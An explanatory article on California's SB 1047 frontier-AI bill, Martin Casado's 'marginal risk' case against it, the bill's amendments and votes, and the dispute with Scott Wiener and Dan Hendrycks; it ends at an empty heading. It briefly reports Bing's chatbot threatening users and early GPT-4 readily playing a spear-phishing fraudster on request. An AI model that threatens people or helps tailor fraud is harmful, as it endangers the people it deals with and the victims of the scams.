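# Martin Casado, SB 1047 and the dispute over AI's marginal risk

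## What would SB 1047 have done, and who fought over it?

SB 1047 was a California bill on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence models. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, the legislature had passed it by the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill would have required a company training such a model to write and publish a safety plan, test the model for catastrophic dangers before releasing it, and answer to the state's Attorney General if it was careless and disaster followed. Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), became one of the bill's loudest opponents. He argued that nobody had shown that AI added dangers beyond those of existing software and the internet, so California had no grounds for a new law. Wiener and Dan Hendrycks, the researcher who runs the Center for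 AI Safety, rejected both that argument and Casado's description of the bill.

Legislators amended the bill several times during the dispute, so some of the complaints apply only to certain versions. This section starts with the final version because that is the one Newsom vetoed.

### The final text

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) set duties for the developer of a "covered model", defined as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, where that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The first condition is a compute threshold, a legal cutoff based on the amount of calculation used in training. A computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, the minimum size covered by the bill's separate rules for large clusters, would take about eleven and a half days at full capacity to reach 10^26. A developer who fine-tuned someone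 else's covered model, meaning trained it further on additional data, came under the act only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

From 2027 a state agency could have reset the two operation counts but not the dollar figures, which moved only with inflation. In his clause-by-clause *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, expected cheaper computing to bring the cost of 10^26 operations below $100 million by then. In that case, the dollar figure would have determined which models the bill covered.

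Casado thought the threshold was low. In Sriram Krishnan's *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, a podcast conversation from August 2024, he mentioned working with several private companies that would do training runs of that size. He also complained that nobody could tell whether to count the money spent on one run, several runs, or five years of work on one model. The bill's definition partly resolved this by counting only the cost of computing, at market prices that the developer reasonably assessed, which excluded salaries and the rest of a start-up's budget. But his complaint was fair for abandoned or repeated runs, which the definition had no rule for.

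All the duties concerned "critical harm". The term took in:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it;
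- other harms to public safety of comparable gravity.

The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model. This is close to a test of marginal risk, the risk a technology adds to what people could already do without it. The other sources included smaller AI models but not rival covered models, so a developer could not excuse a dangerous output by pointing to a competitor's equally dangerous system.

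The bill required the developer, before training began, to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out the precautions, the testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the Attorney General the full version on request. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model.

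The shutdown duty worried people who build on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter (many writers call them "open source"), because nobody can recall copies from thousands of strangers' computers. The final text limited a "full shutdown" to training and to models and copies that the developer controlled. Responsibility for altered copies was less clear. Zvi Mowshowitz read the bill as holding the original developer responsible for a modified copy unless someone else had put more than $10 million, and the matching number of operations, into fine-tuning it. The enrolled wording does not quite match that reading. Its clause on fine-tuned "derivatives" covered copies whose fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations but cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, it would leave out cheap fine-tunes. This looks like a drafting slip, and it affected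 the issue that open-weight developers cared about most.

From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted audit report. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's parameters. The bill would also have protected employees from retaliation for taking concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. This protection would have extended to concerns about models too small to be covered by the rest of the bill, if the employee had reasonable cause to think they were dangerous.

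The Attorney General would have enforced these requirements in civil court. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, and a court order to stop or correct a violation.

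Under these duties, companies would have had to take reasonable care, the ordinary legal standard of caution. A court would consider the quality of a company's protocol, whether the company had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similar models, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. California law already made people liable for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, so Zvi Mowshowitz thought the bill mainly added transparency. In his view, a careless company would face ruinous lawsuits after a catastrophe with or without the bill, but SB 1047 would let the public read its plan and test results beforehand.

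### Earlier versions

The bill was stricter in the spring. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, describes the text of 20 March. That version had no dollar threshold and covered any model that developers could expect to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. As algorithms improve, cheaper models reach the same performance, so this clause could eventually have covered small companies. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability. The developer had to certify that determination under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not make the determination could still train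 the model, but under stricter safeguards.

By June the bill included the $100 million threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), its analysis for the 18 June hearing, lists further amendments that removed the exemption for models developers had judged safe in advance and introduced outside audits from 2028. The committee openly supported the bill, calling its requirements "not onerous" and telling the open-source community to "rest easy" about kill switches. But the definition of a shutdown in the same document applied the words "controlled by a developer" only to derivatives, not to the covered model itself, so the worry about kill switches had some basis in the bill's wording until August.

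The largest amendments came in August. The AI company Anthropic had offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, and many of the changes followed its suggestions. The June version still required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that they would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The August version instead required them to take reasonable care. This replaced a requirement to be confident about an outcome with a test of whether the company had behaved as a careful developer would, which courts routinely judge in negligence cases. Legislators also dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have received the companies' certifications and accredited their auditors. They removed the perjury clause and a rule that would have made developers publish uniform prices.

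| | Text of 20 March | Text before the committee on 18 June | Final text, late August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Same as June |
| Fine-tuned models | No separate line in the committee's summary | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |
| Developer's standard | "Positive safety determination", or extra safeguards | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
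| State body | Frontier Model Division | The Division, under a five-member board | A nine-member board, no Division |
| Outside audits | No fixed yearly duty | From 2028, by accredited auditors | Every year from 2026 |

Casado found the bill "such a moving target" that he preferred to describe its spirit. He told Sriram Krishnan that, roughly, a state entity would audit models over a certain size, but none of the three texts in the table worked that way. The June text had a state office accredit private auditors, and the final text had companies hire private auditors who followed state rules. Casado was more accurate about liability when he said that a developer would face some if it had neglected best practices and a catastrophe followed.

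### The people

Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represents San Francisco in the state senate, became known for laws on housing and LGBTQ rights. After the veto, his statement *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* described SB 1047 as common-sense protection against AI-aided cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and automated crime.

Three advocacy groups co-sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped develop it and campaigned for it. Economic Security California Action works mainly on economic policy, Encode Justice is a youth organisation concerned with AI, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of Hendrycks's centre. Hendrycks trained as a machine learning researcher at Berkeley and is known in the field for widely used tests of language models. In May 2023 his centre published a one-sentence statement, signed by the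 heads of several leading AI companies, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Casado called Hendrycks a great researcher and had been a fan of his work. Before the bill, he had also been "a huge fan" of Wiener's.

Casado's field is computer networking. According to the interview *This feels like 1996*, he helped pioneer software-defined networking, which moves control of a network from individual switches into central software. He co-founded Nicira to sell the technique, and VMware bought the company in 2012. At a16z he came to lead infrastructure investing, which includes much of the firm's AI investing, so he had money at stake. He acknowledged this to Fortune (2024) that December: "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" He added that people like him should be one voice in the debate but should not lead it.

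Casado's account of how he came to the bill begins with the AI hearings in Washington convened by Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate. Along the way, he heard that California had what he considered the most pernicious bill of all, and he decided that fighting it was the best use of his time. He told Sriram Krishnan that its backers had kept it "pretty secret until pretty late in process". The public record does not support this, since the Senate committee's analysis for 2 April already named the three co-sponsors and the industry groups in opposition. Perhaps he meant that few people in Silicon Valley had noticed. He feared that unclear liability would lead Meta to stop releasing open-weight models, which he thought start-ups depend on.

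Casado was drawing on his memory of earlier arguments over whether the internet needed new law. He had helped create and teach a Stanford course on cybersecurity policy with William Perry, Bill Clinton's former defense secretary. He thought the rules that came out of those arguments were more even-handed than SB 1047, even though the internet had by then produced real attacks. Policy meetings on AI seemed to him to repeat the same debate. "Wait, that's not AI. That's all computers," he remembered thinking at one of them, in a conversation that a16z published.

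He also recalled "size limits on compute in the late 90s", a "laughably bad idea" that went away. He seems to have meant the American export controls on fast computers. Washington also restricted exports of strong encryption that decade, over the protests of programmers and software companies, and lifted most of those restrictions in 2000. In a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*, the firm's interviewer went further and claimed that, by the bill's parameters, a 1990s Macintosh G4 would have counted as a national security threat. Taken literally, this is wildly wrong, because a G4 performed something like a billion operations a second and would have needed about three billion years to reach 10^26. The G4 did run into the export limits of its time, though, and those limits were outdated within a few years. Export controls restrict who may buy a machine abroad, while SB 1047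 put duties on the developer at home, so the history is more relevant to fixed thresholds than to safety plans.

### From introduction to veto, 2024

Press accounts differ on some of the vote counts. The counts here come from the Assembly committee's analysis and from services that copy the legislature's records: FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) and Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024).

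- **7 February:** Wiener introduced the bill.
- **2 April:** The Senate Judiciary Committee heard the version of 20 March.
- **16 May:** A second Senate committee approved the bill 5–0, with two members not voting.
- **21 May:** The full Senate passed it 32–1.
- **18 June:** The Assembly's privacy committee approved it 8–0, with three members not voting, according to the roll call at Open States.
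- **19 and 22 August:** The legislature published the last two amended texts.
- **28 August:** The Assembly passed the bill with 48 votes in favour, in a chamber of 80 where 41 are enough.
- **29 August:** The Senate, which had voted in May on a much stricter text, accepted the Assembly's changes.
- **9 September:** The bill went to the governor.
- **29 September:** Newsom vetoed it.

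## What did Casado mean by marginal risk, and does his argument work?

Casado's central argument against SB 1047 stayed the same through the bill's many revisions, and he kept making it after the veto. He said lawmakers should write new rules for AI only once somebody has shown that it carries "marginal risk". He credited the idea to academics. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) had worked it out in February 2024 for open-weight models, which some researchers feared would help criminals with fraud, hacking and bioweapons. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer science professor whom Casado often cited, was one of the paper's 25 authors.

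They asked how much risk open-weight models add to what society faces without them. The answer depends on the baseline, meaning whatever one compares the model with: a search engine, ordinary software, or a closed model that people can already use. Their method has six steps, adapted from the way computer security specialists analyse threats:

1. Name the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
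2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk or gets past the defences. A chatbot that repeats what Wikipedia has on a virus adds nothing.
5. Ask how easily people could build new defences, perhaps with AI.
6. State the assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve.

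Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk to be low for hacking, because hackers already had automated tools for finding flaws in software, defenders could use AI for the same job, and nobody had documented criminals succeeding at it with open models. That judgment assumed defenders would keep their better access to the best tools. For fake sexual images of real people, they judged the marginal risk to be considerable. Photoshop had long made such images possible, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 of them with older techniques. But open models made the abuse much easier, because people could now tune one to depict a particular person, and then anyone could use it without skill.

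### An amount or a kind?

Casado (2024) defined the term differently from Kapoor and colleagues, who treat marginal risk as an amount that can be large or small. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, which Fortune published on 14 December 2024, he called marginal risk "a new class of risk" that requires "a paradigmatic shift in policy". Under his definition, a risk counts as marginal only if it is new in kind.

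A hypothetical example shows how much the definitions differ. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attacks a year on companies and 1 percent succeed, so 10 succeed. An AI model then makes attacking cheaper, and the criminals make 5,000 attacks a year with the same success rate, so 50 succeed. The marginal risk is 40 more successful attacks a year by the academics' definition but zero by Casado's, because all 5,000 attacks are of a familiar type.

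The figure of 40 depends on the baseline and on how companies respond. If older AI models would already have led criminals to make 4,500 attacks, the new model adds only 500 attacks and 5 successes. If companies respond with filters that halve the success rate, 5,000 attacks produce 25 successes, which is 15 more than the original 10. Researchers often measure something narrower called uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the baseline tools. A laboratory that measured uplift per attempt would find none here, because 1 percent of attacks succeed either way and all the extra harm comes from the larger number of attacks.

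Casado told Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that a caller had once pretended to be him, in prison and needing money. His father had been heading out of the door with $10,000. Casado publicly blamed AI, but the police then told him that they knew the gang and that the caller was a person muffling his voice. In the podcast's *AI Safety Regulations* episode, recorded in mid-2024, he concluded that people ascribe superpowers to AI, and added that even an AI able to do the same thing would not be a paradigm shift. That last claim follows from his definition, but software that could place millions of such calls could still harm many more families.

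Casado's stricter test has some merit. He was asking when society needs a new *kind* of law, and a rise in ordinary fraud might only call for more investigators or heavier sentences. But an increase in volume can also make an existing defence fail. Kapoor and colleagues gave the example of AI-made child abuse images, which might overwhelm the police who investigate such crimes. At that point an old class of risk may well need a new policy. Casado's definition rules this out in advance, which weakens the argument he built on it.

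### The argument and the internet precedent

Put together from the essay and his interviews, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI is software, and existing law already governs software, including the software in cars, aircraft and medical devices.
2. Lawmakers should depart from that law only when somebody has shown that a technology changes the risks.
3. The early internet did change them, and even then lawmakers regulated what people did with it and left the technology open.
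4. Nobody has shown a comparable change for AI.
5. So lawmakers have no grounds for a law like SB 1047, which regulates the making of AI models.

The fourth premise is an empirical claim about AI systems, and a later section examines the evidence. The rest of the argument can be judged separately.

Casado defends the second premise by arguing that a lawmaker who does not know what has changed cannot tell whether a rule will cover the dangerous activity, miss it, or push people towards something worse, and that the rule will hinder innovation either way. In the August 2024 conversation with Sriram Krishnan, his test was whether AI "changes what you can do relative to software connected to a network". Krishnan, then his colleague at a16z, put it more plainly, challenging people to show him something a model could do that a college student could not do with Google.

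These baselines are very favourable to AI. When Labenz suggested that a malicious model might search a victim's computer more cleverly than ordinary malware, Casado answered that attackers could already send stolen data to a group of people to analyse. They could, but skilled people cost money and take time to recruit. If the baseline includes anything that software plus enough experts could do, a model that replaces the experts adds no risk by definition. The six-step method avoids this by first specifying who the attacker is and what resources he has.

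Casado pointed to two changes that came with the internet. One was the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine in November 1988 and disabled several thousand of them. The other was what he called asymmetry. A country that ran its economy on networks was more exposed to attack than an enemy that did not, whereas under the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction, both sides had the same reason to hold back. He thought these were good arguments for a paradigm shift. But after years of debate, the United States chose to regulate applications and industries and to leave "the math and the computer science" alone.

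The worm's aftermath partly supports him. Prosecutors convicted its author, a graduate student, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes what people do to other people's computers. But Congress had passed that act in 1986, two years before the worm, so the case is weak evidence for waiting to legislate until a new class of attack has appeared. American policy also focused on uses less consistently than he suggested. His own essay credits export restrictions on computer chips with "limited but likely positive outcomes", and those restrict hardware regardless of how the buyer intends to use it.

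It is also unclear what passing his test would achieve. If the internet passed it and lawmakers still left the technology alone, a demonstrated new risk from AI might not justify rules for developers either. Casado, who had worked in the nuclear weapons programme at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, answered Labenz by accepting that a single mechanism with massive destructive power deserves special treatment. He named chain reactions and biological replication as examples because both grow exponentially, and said computer systems had never behaved like that. But a worm, which he had used as his model of a new computer risk, is a program that replicates, and it spreads exponentially in its early hours.

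### Labenz's objections

Labenz, who had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, suggested to Casado one way AI might differ from earlier technology. AI models are "trained, not engineered", he said, and their makers generally do not know what a model will be able to do, even when they deploy it. Casado replied that nobody had understood the internet either. Its engineers had worried that computers would all back off from a congested network and then all resume at once, which might bring down the whole system. Nobody could prove large programs correct, he said, and nobody knew what it would mean to put children, businesses or power stations online.

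This is a good answer to the claim that unpredictability alone calls for new law, but it does not fully answer Labenz's point. The internet's designers knew how their protocols handled a packet of data but were unsure what would happen when millions of people used them. A model's developer may not know whether the model itself can write a working cyberattack until somebody tries it. Testing before release can reduce that kind of ignorance. Labenz thought such testing was reasonable to demand, and SB 1047 would have required it.

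They then discussed who should be responsible for misuse. Labenz had found that simply telling the early GPT-4 to act as a spear-phisher, a fraudster who tailors messages to one victim, was enough to make it do so. He asked whether Meta should bear any responsibility if it released an open model that did this. Casado said no, unless Meta had trained the model for crime. He compared it with Metasploit, a free toolkit for breaking into computers that defenders also rely on, and pointed out that the law targets the criminals who misuse it.

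Labenz moved to the harder case of calling agents, services that take a phone number and a goal and hold the whole conversation themselves. The question was whether the company shares the blame if a customer orders one to scam or threaten somebody. "Why not the telephone company?" Casado asked, noting that America does not hold gun makers liable. But when Labenz proposed that such a company should make its system refuse egregiously criminal requests, Casado said, "I think that's totally fair."

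He immediately limited this to a company that has done nearly all the work of a crime for its customers and whose product is used mainly for crime. Few calling agents would fit that description, so the qualification withdraws much of his concession. Still, the two men briefly agreed that a provider of a general-purpose product can have a duty before any harm occurs. Casado would accept that duty for a finished service but not for the model underneath it.

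### Regulating use

As an alternative, he told Krishnan that he would fund a lot of research into marginal risk and keep any new rules consistent with existing software law. If the research did not catch up in time, "which may be the case", he would regulate applications, starting with deepfakes, child abuse material and the leaking of personal data. None of these needs a $100 million model, so a compute threshold would miss them. They are also mostly old harms made easier, so Casado was willing to legislate on risks that his definition of marginal risk leaves out, provided the law regulated how AI was used.

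The firm turned this into a slogan. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, posted on a16z's site on 27 January, Perault (2025) argued that no single law governs how computers are built, but anyone who commits a crime with one is liable. Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, later discussed the idea with Casado and the chief legal officer, Jai Ramaswamy, in AI + a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (20 January 2026). Ramaswamy gave the example of malware, which is legal to write in America, partly because security testers need it, but illegal to send to damage other people's machines. Casado added that lawmakers can describe a harmful use but have no stable definition of AI, so rules for development will always have loopholes.

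By then he was clearer about what would change his mind. He would consider regulating development if somebody showed that a method of building AI was itself damaging or produced something nobody could contain. "We have not shown that at all," he said. But the first demonstration that a system can't be contained could itself be a disaster. Punishing misuse also deters only people who fear being caught and does nothing about accidents, so it suits fraud much better than the mass-casualty harms in SB 1047.

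Perault raised the common complaint that governments waited to regulate social media and regretted it. Casado answered that social media was a use of the internet, and that nobody sensible wishes the internet away because of it. Ramaswamy said that nobody in 1998 could have foreseen what it would become. He meant this as an argument for patience, but it also suggests that an industry may be very hard to change by the time its harms are clear.

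Casado accepted much weaker evidence for the harms of regulation than he wanted for the risks of AI. "Uncertainty really is death," he said of start-ups, and his example was an investor who had withdrawn an offer of funding in the previous two weeks because of worries about future rules. This is a single anecdote about laws that did not yet exist, though it may well have happened as he told it.

### What the academics wrote

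In his essay, Casado appeals to "a highly respected collection of organized experts" without naming them. In conversation he usually named Song, who had been Hendrycks's adviser at Berkeley. According to Casado, she thought it was too early to make policy because marginal risk was still a research question.

The obvious candidate for the experts' view is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), a statement by Song and sixteen others dated 24 September, five days before the veto. It supports Casado on several points. The signatories called scientific understanding of AI risk "quite limited" and wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy". They recommended studying marginal risk against a baseline such as search engines and saw no solid evidence for the compute thresholds in American and European rules.

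Bommasani and colleagues did not, however, conclude that it was too early for policy. They wrote that transparency requirements for advanced models would help researchers analyse the risks, and that a registry of capable models might help too. They wanted an early-warning system as soon as possible because they expected "significantly more powerful and risky AI models" in the near future. They rejected both strong regulation aimed at extreme risks and having no regulation. They used "marginal risk" to mean *additional* risk, and their text does not include Casado's "new class".

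Song's own remarks are consistent with both readings. In a talk that October, *A Sociotechnical Approach to a Safe, Responsible AI Future*, Song (2024) recalled that many in the field had signed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI. She said that people must reduce the risks while fostering innovation. On stage with Casado in December, she spoke of "a madness about AI regulation" and counted 120 federal proposals and 600 more in the states within a year, Brice (2024) reported in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*. She thought many of them were rushed. Song therefore shared Casado's opposition to hasty bills, but he overstated how much she agreed with him.

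The gap grew after that. In June 2025 a working group that Newsom had set up after the veto published its advice, to which Song contributed. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, counted prediction, modelling, simulation and historical experience as evidence alongside observed harm. They also drew a different lesson from the internet's history than Casado did, arguing that risk assessment should start early because early design choices had lasting effects. A month later all seventeen signatories of the 2024 statement, with three new co-authors, recommended that governments require major AI companies to disclose their safety practices to the public. They still favoured research on marginal risk and distrusted compute thresholds. In the January 2026 podcast, Casado still cited Song for the view that marginal risk was an open question, but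 he didn't mention the disclosure rules she had endorsed.

### Acting before proof

Casado sometimes treated an open question as if it had been answered in his favour. In his essay he first complains that talk of marginal risk rests on "research questions and hypotheticals", and a few lines later he declares that AI "appears to be tremendously safe". Even if nobody has shown the risk, the claim that it is small needs evidence of its own. Kapoor and colleagues found that six of the seven misuse studies they reviewed were incomplete, but they were careful to point out that this did not make the studies wrong. They also warned that their method does not cover dangers nobody has thought of.

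Casado told Krishnan that people had lived with these models for five years without any sign of growing danger. That is weak evidence about rare disasters. If AI had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, a figure chosen only for illustration, there would still be a 59 percent chance of five years without one (0.9⁵). The models of those years were also weaker than the ones SB 1047 was meant to cover.

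Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quoted Casado's essay as an example of a wider movement whose demand for evidence, they argued, is self-defeating. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in early 2023, the company patched it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are hard to measure, and others have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, completed nine flights before breaking apart on its tenth. Casper and his colleagues also recalled that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had called for more research to delay regulation, and complained that five of the seventeen academics had not disclosed their ties to companies. These are reasons to check who is asking for evidence, but they do not show that Casado was wrong to ask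 for it.

More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguished rules on *what* developers may do with AI from rules on *how* they do it. They accepted that thin evidence can justify postponing the first kind, such as a ban on certain models. But they thought it was a reason to adopt the second kind, such as duties to register a model, assess its risks or report incidents, because these rules produce the missing information. They listed fifteen such measures and found that in February 2025 the United States had adopted one, a government institute to study AI. They called the burden of a registration rule practically negligible without measuring it, and Casado would have disputed that on behalf of start-ups.

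Most of SB 1047 regulated how developers work, through requirements such as safety plans and audits. Casado's argument is weak against these rules, since they would have led developers to fund some of the research he said he wanted. It is stronger against the ban on releasing a dangerous model. But that ban depended on evidence about the particular model, and the bill's definition of critical harm already included a rough test of marginal risk. His remaining worry, that unclear liability would discourage open-weight releases, does not depend on marginal risk.

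## What did Wiener, Hendrycks and Casado accuse each other of?

Wiener mainly accused the bill's opponents of misdescribing it. On 1 July 2024, he wrote to the leaders of a16z and of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains start-ups (Wiener 2024, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*). A16z answered on 2 August with a fourteen-page legal letter, *Senate Bill 1047* (Andreessen Horowitz 2024), signed by its chief legal officer, Jai Ramaswamy. Casado was not named in Wiener's letter and did not sign the reply. His own accusations were mostly about the motives and competence of the people behind the bill.

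### The bill's text

Y Combinator had warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". This was false. The bill at the time required developers to certify a model's risks under penalty of perjury, but, as Wiener replied, perjury requires lying on purpose, so a mistaken forecast would not qualify. A16z had made a narrower claim, that the bill would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability on model developers". Wiener called this misleading. When a16z defended the sentence in August, it quoted the sentence with a different ending, "startups and their founders".

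Ramaswamy conceded that perjury generally requires purposeful conduct, but he worried that an officer would have to swear to the size of harms nobody could predict, and might be prosecuted for leaving out some unlikely disaster. California's perjury law supports him a little, because it also covers people who swear without qualification to something they do not know to be true. An officer could address that by stating the uncertainty. Ramaswamy's better point was that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates much less informative. Legislators dropped the perjury clause later that month. Casado did not mention prison when he described the bill's liability to Sriram Krishnan.

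The firm went further in its publicity. *Lies and deception*, an article the journalist Garrison Lovely co-wrote against the a16z campaign, quotes the firm's claim that developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes. The bill asked for "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full or practical certainty. Ramaswamy quoted that definition in his letter, so the firm knew of it by August at the latest.

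On start-ups, Wiener overstated his case when he wrote that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that it also covered a company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost. That is still a lot of computing, and would cost about $30 million at a rate of $100 million for 10^26 operations. In August, legislators added a $10 million minimum cost for fine-tuning.

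But Ramaswamy also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The duties fell on developers, meaning those who had trained the model or fine-tuned it on that large scale. He then wrongly counted three existing models, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4, as already over the threshold. He had applied the limit for fine-tuning to figures for the models' original training, for which the limit was 10^26, and none of them had reached that.

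His more serious argument was that many AI start-ups had raised well over $100 million and might soon spend that much training a model. Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, asked why a company that could spend that much could not afford to test its model and report the results. Settling this would require knowing what compliance would cost, which neither Ramaswamy nor Wiener estimated.

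Wiener and Ramaswamy also disagreed about whether the liability was new. Wiener wrote that injured people could already sue any developer under ordinary tort law, whereas his bill let only the Attorney General sue, and only if a careless developer's model caused a catastrophe. Ramaswamy replied that contracts between developers and users usually block negligence claims for purely financial losses. That matters little for mass casualties, because the victims have no contract with the developer and have lost more than money. He was right, though, that fines tied to the cost of computing, and court orders to shut down or delete a model, went beyond tort law.

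Wiener's claim of "only after a catastrophe" was also wrong. Anthropic was asking him that summer to give up enforcement *before* harm occurred, and Lovely reported that Wiener was reluctant to do so. Casado made this liability his main complaint in December, when he told Brice that it broke with 30 to 40 years of software policy, though he added, "Maybe it's something worth doing with AI, maybe."

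In the argument over open-weight models, Wiener wrote that the shutdown duty applied only to models within the developer's control and that a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear". The amendment had not made it clear because, as Ramaswamy pointed out, the words about control still covered only derivatives until August. A court might have agreed with Wiener anyway, since the bill treated copies as derivatives. Ramaswamy also claimed that every developer would need a kill switch because nobody knows before training whether a model will be covered. It is hard to believe that companies that budget for $100 million of computing in advance would not know.

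Some open releases would have been illegal even with perfect drafting, so "ban on open source" exaggerated a real restriction. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a broadly favourable analysis of an earlier version, accepted that the bill in effect banned the open release of models with hazardous capabilities and considered this a reasonable tradeoff.

Casado supported his fear about Meta's open models by telling Krishnan that the company had already withheld one in the European Union because of "similar legislation". Ramaswamy gave the same example and also cited Apple. But Meta's difficulty was with European privacy law, and Apple had delayed features because of a competition law. Both cases suggest that companies hold back products when they find the law unclear, but neither provides much evidence about safety testing.

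Y Combinator had also argued that companies would leave California to escape the bill, and a16z had said much the same. Wiener answered that leaving would not help, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, "the same way that California's data privacy laws work". The privacy law includes explicit wording to that effect. Ramaswamy noted that SB 1047 did not, and argued that courts would presume it did not apply outside California. In the same letter, he argued that the bill violated the Constitution because it burdened commerce between states too heavily. Lawyers often make alternative arguments like these, but if the bill did not apply to out-of-state developers, it would burden them little.

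### Motives

Casado explained the bill to Krishnan as a case of "Baptists and bootleggers". The phrase comes from the economics of regulation, where it refers to two groups that supported bans on Sunday liquor sales, Baptists out of conviction and bootleggers because they sold liquor illegally. Casado's Baptists were people who sincerely feared that AI would destroy humanity. He traced their ideas to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He called the book great but said it was a thought experiment about an ideal machine. In his account, a few rich donors then funded organisations that applied those fears to real systems.

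Supporters' recollections support part of this history. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, recalls that a friend of the movement explained AI risk to Wiener some months before he took up the subject. Pirate Wires (2024), an online magazine critical of the bill, reported that Hendrycks's centre had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz largely funds. Casado named Moskovitz among the donors and, "to some extent", Reid Hoffman, but Astral Codex Ten lists Hoffman among the bill's influential opponents.

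The genealogy also leaves people out. Economic Security California Action supported the bill because of its public computing cluster, which would have given academics cheap access to large machines. Wiener and two leaders of the co-sponsoring groups told Lovely that they cared far more about catastrophes well short of extinction, which is consistent with the bill's definition of critical harm.

Casado had more trouble finding a company that stood to profit from SB 1047. In his *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), prepared for one of Schumer's hearings, he had warned that large technology companies would use AI rules to shut out competitors. But OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. That left Anthropic, which he thought would benefit if courts judged every company's precautions by those of the company that spent most on safety. The worry was reasonable, since the final text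 required courts to compare a developer's protocol with those of others. But this comparison would not have forced every company to match Anthropic, and Anthropic had spent the summer asking for a weaker bill.

Casado called Wiener "a rogue politician" who had ignored the founders and professors who spoke to him, and described SB 1047 as "a political gambit by one person". He also said that Wiener had no background in the subject and probably did not understand why the bill was so bad, which would make Wiener more mistaken than self-serving.

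Casado's charge that Wiener did not listen is the easiest to check. Wiener published an outline in September 2023, five months before introducing the bill, and by his account Y Combinator was among the first he asked for comments. In July 2024 he complained that neither Y Combinator nor Andreessen Horowitz had sent a detailed proposal. Ramaswamy's reply contained many objections but no draft amendments. By then Wiener had added the $100 million threshold, partly to exempt start-ups, and in August he accepted many of Anthropic's changes. He refused to give up the bill's central duties, which may be what Casado meant.

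#### Gray Swan and a16z's portfolio

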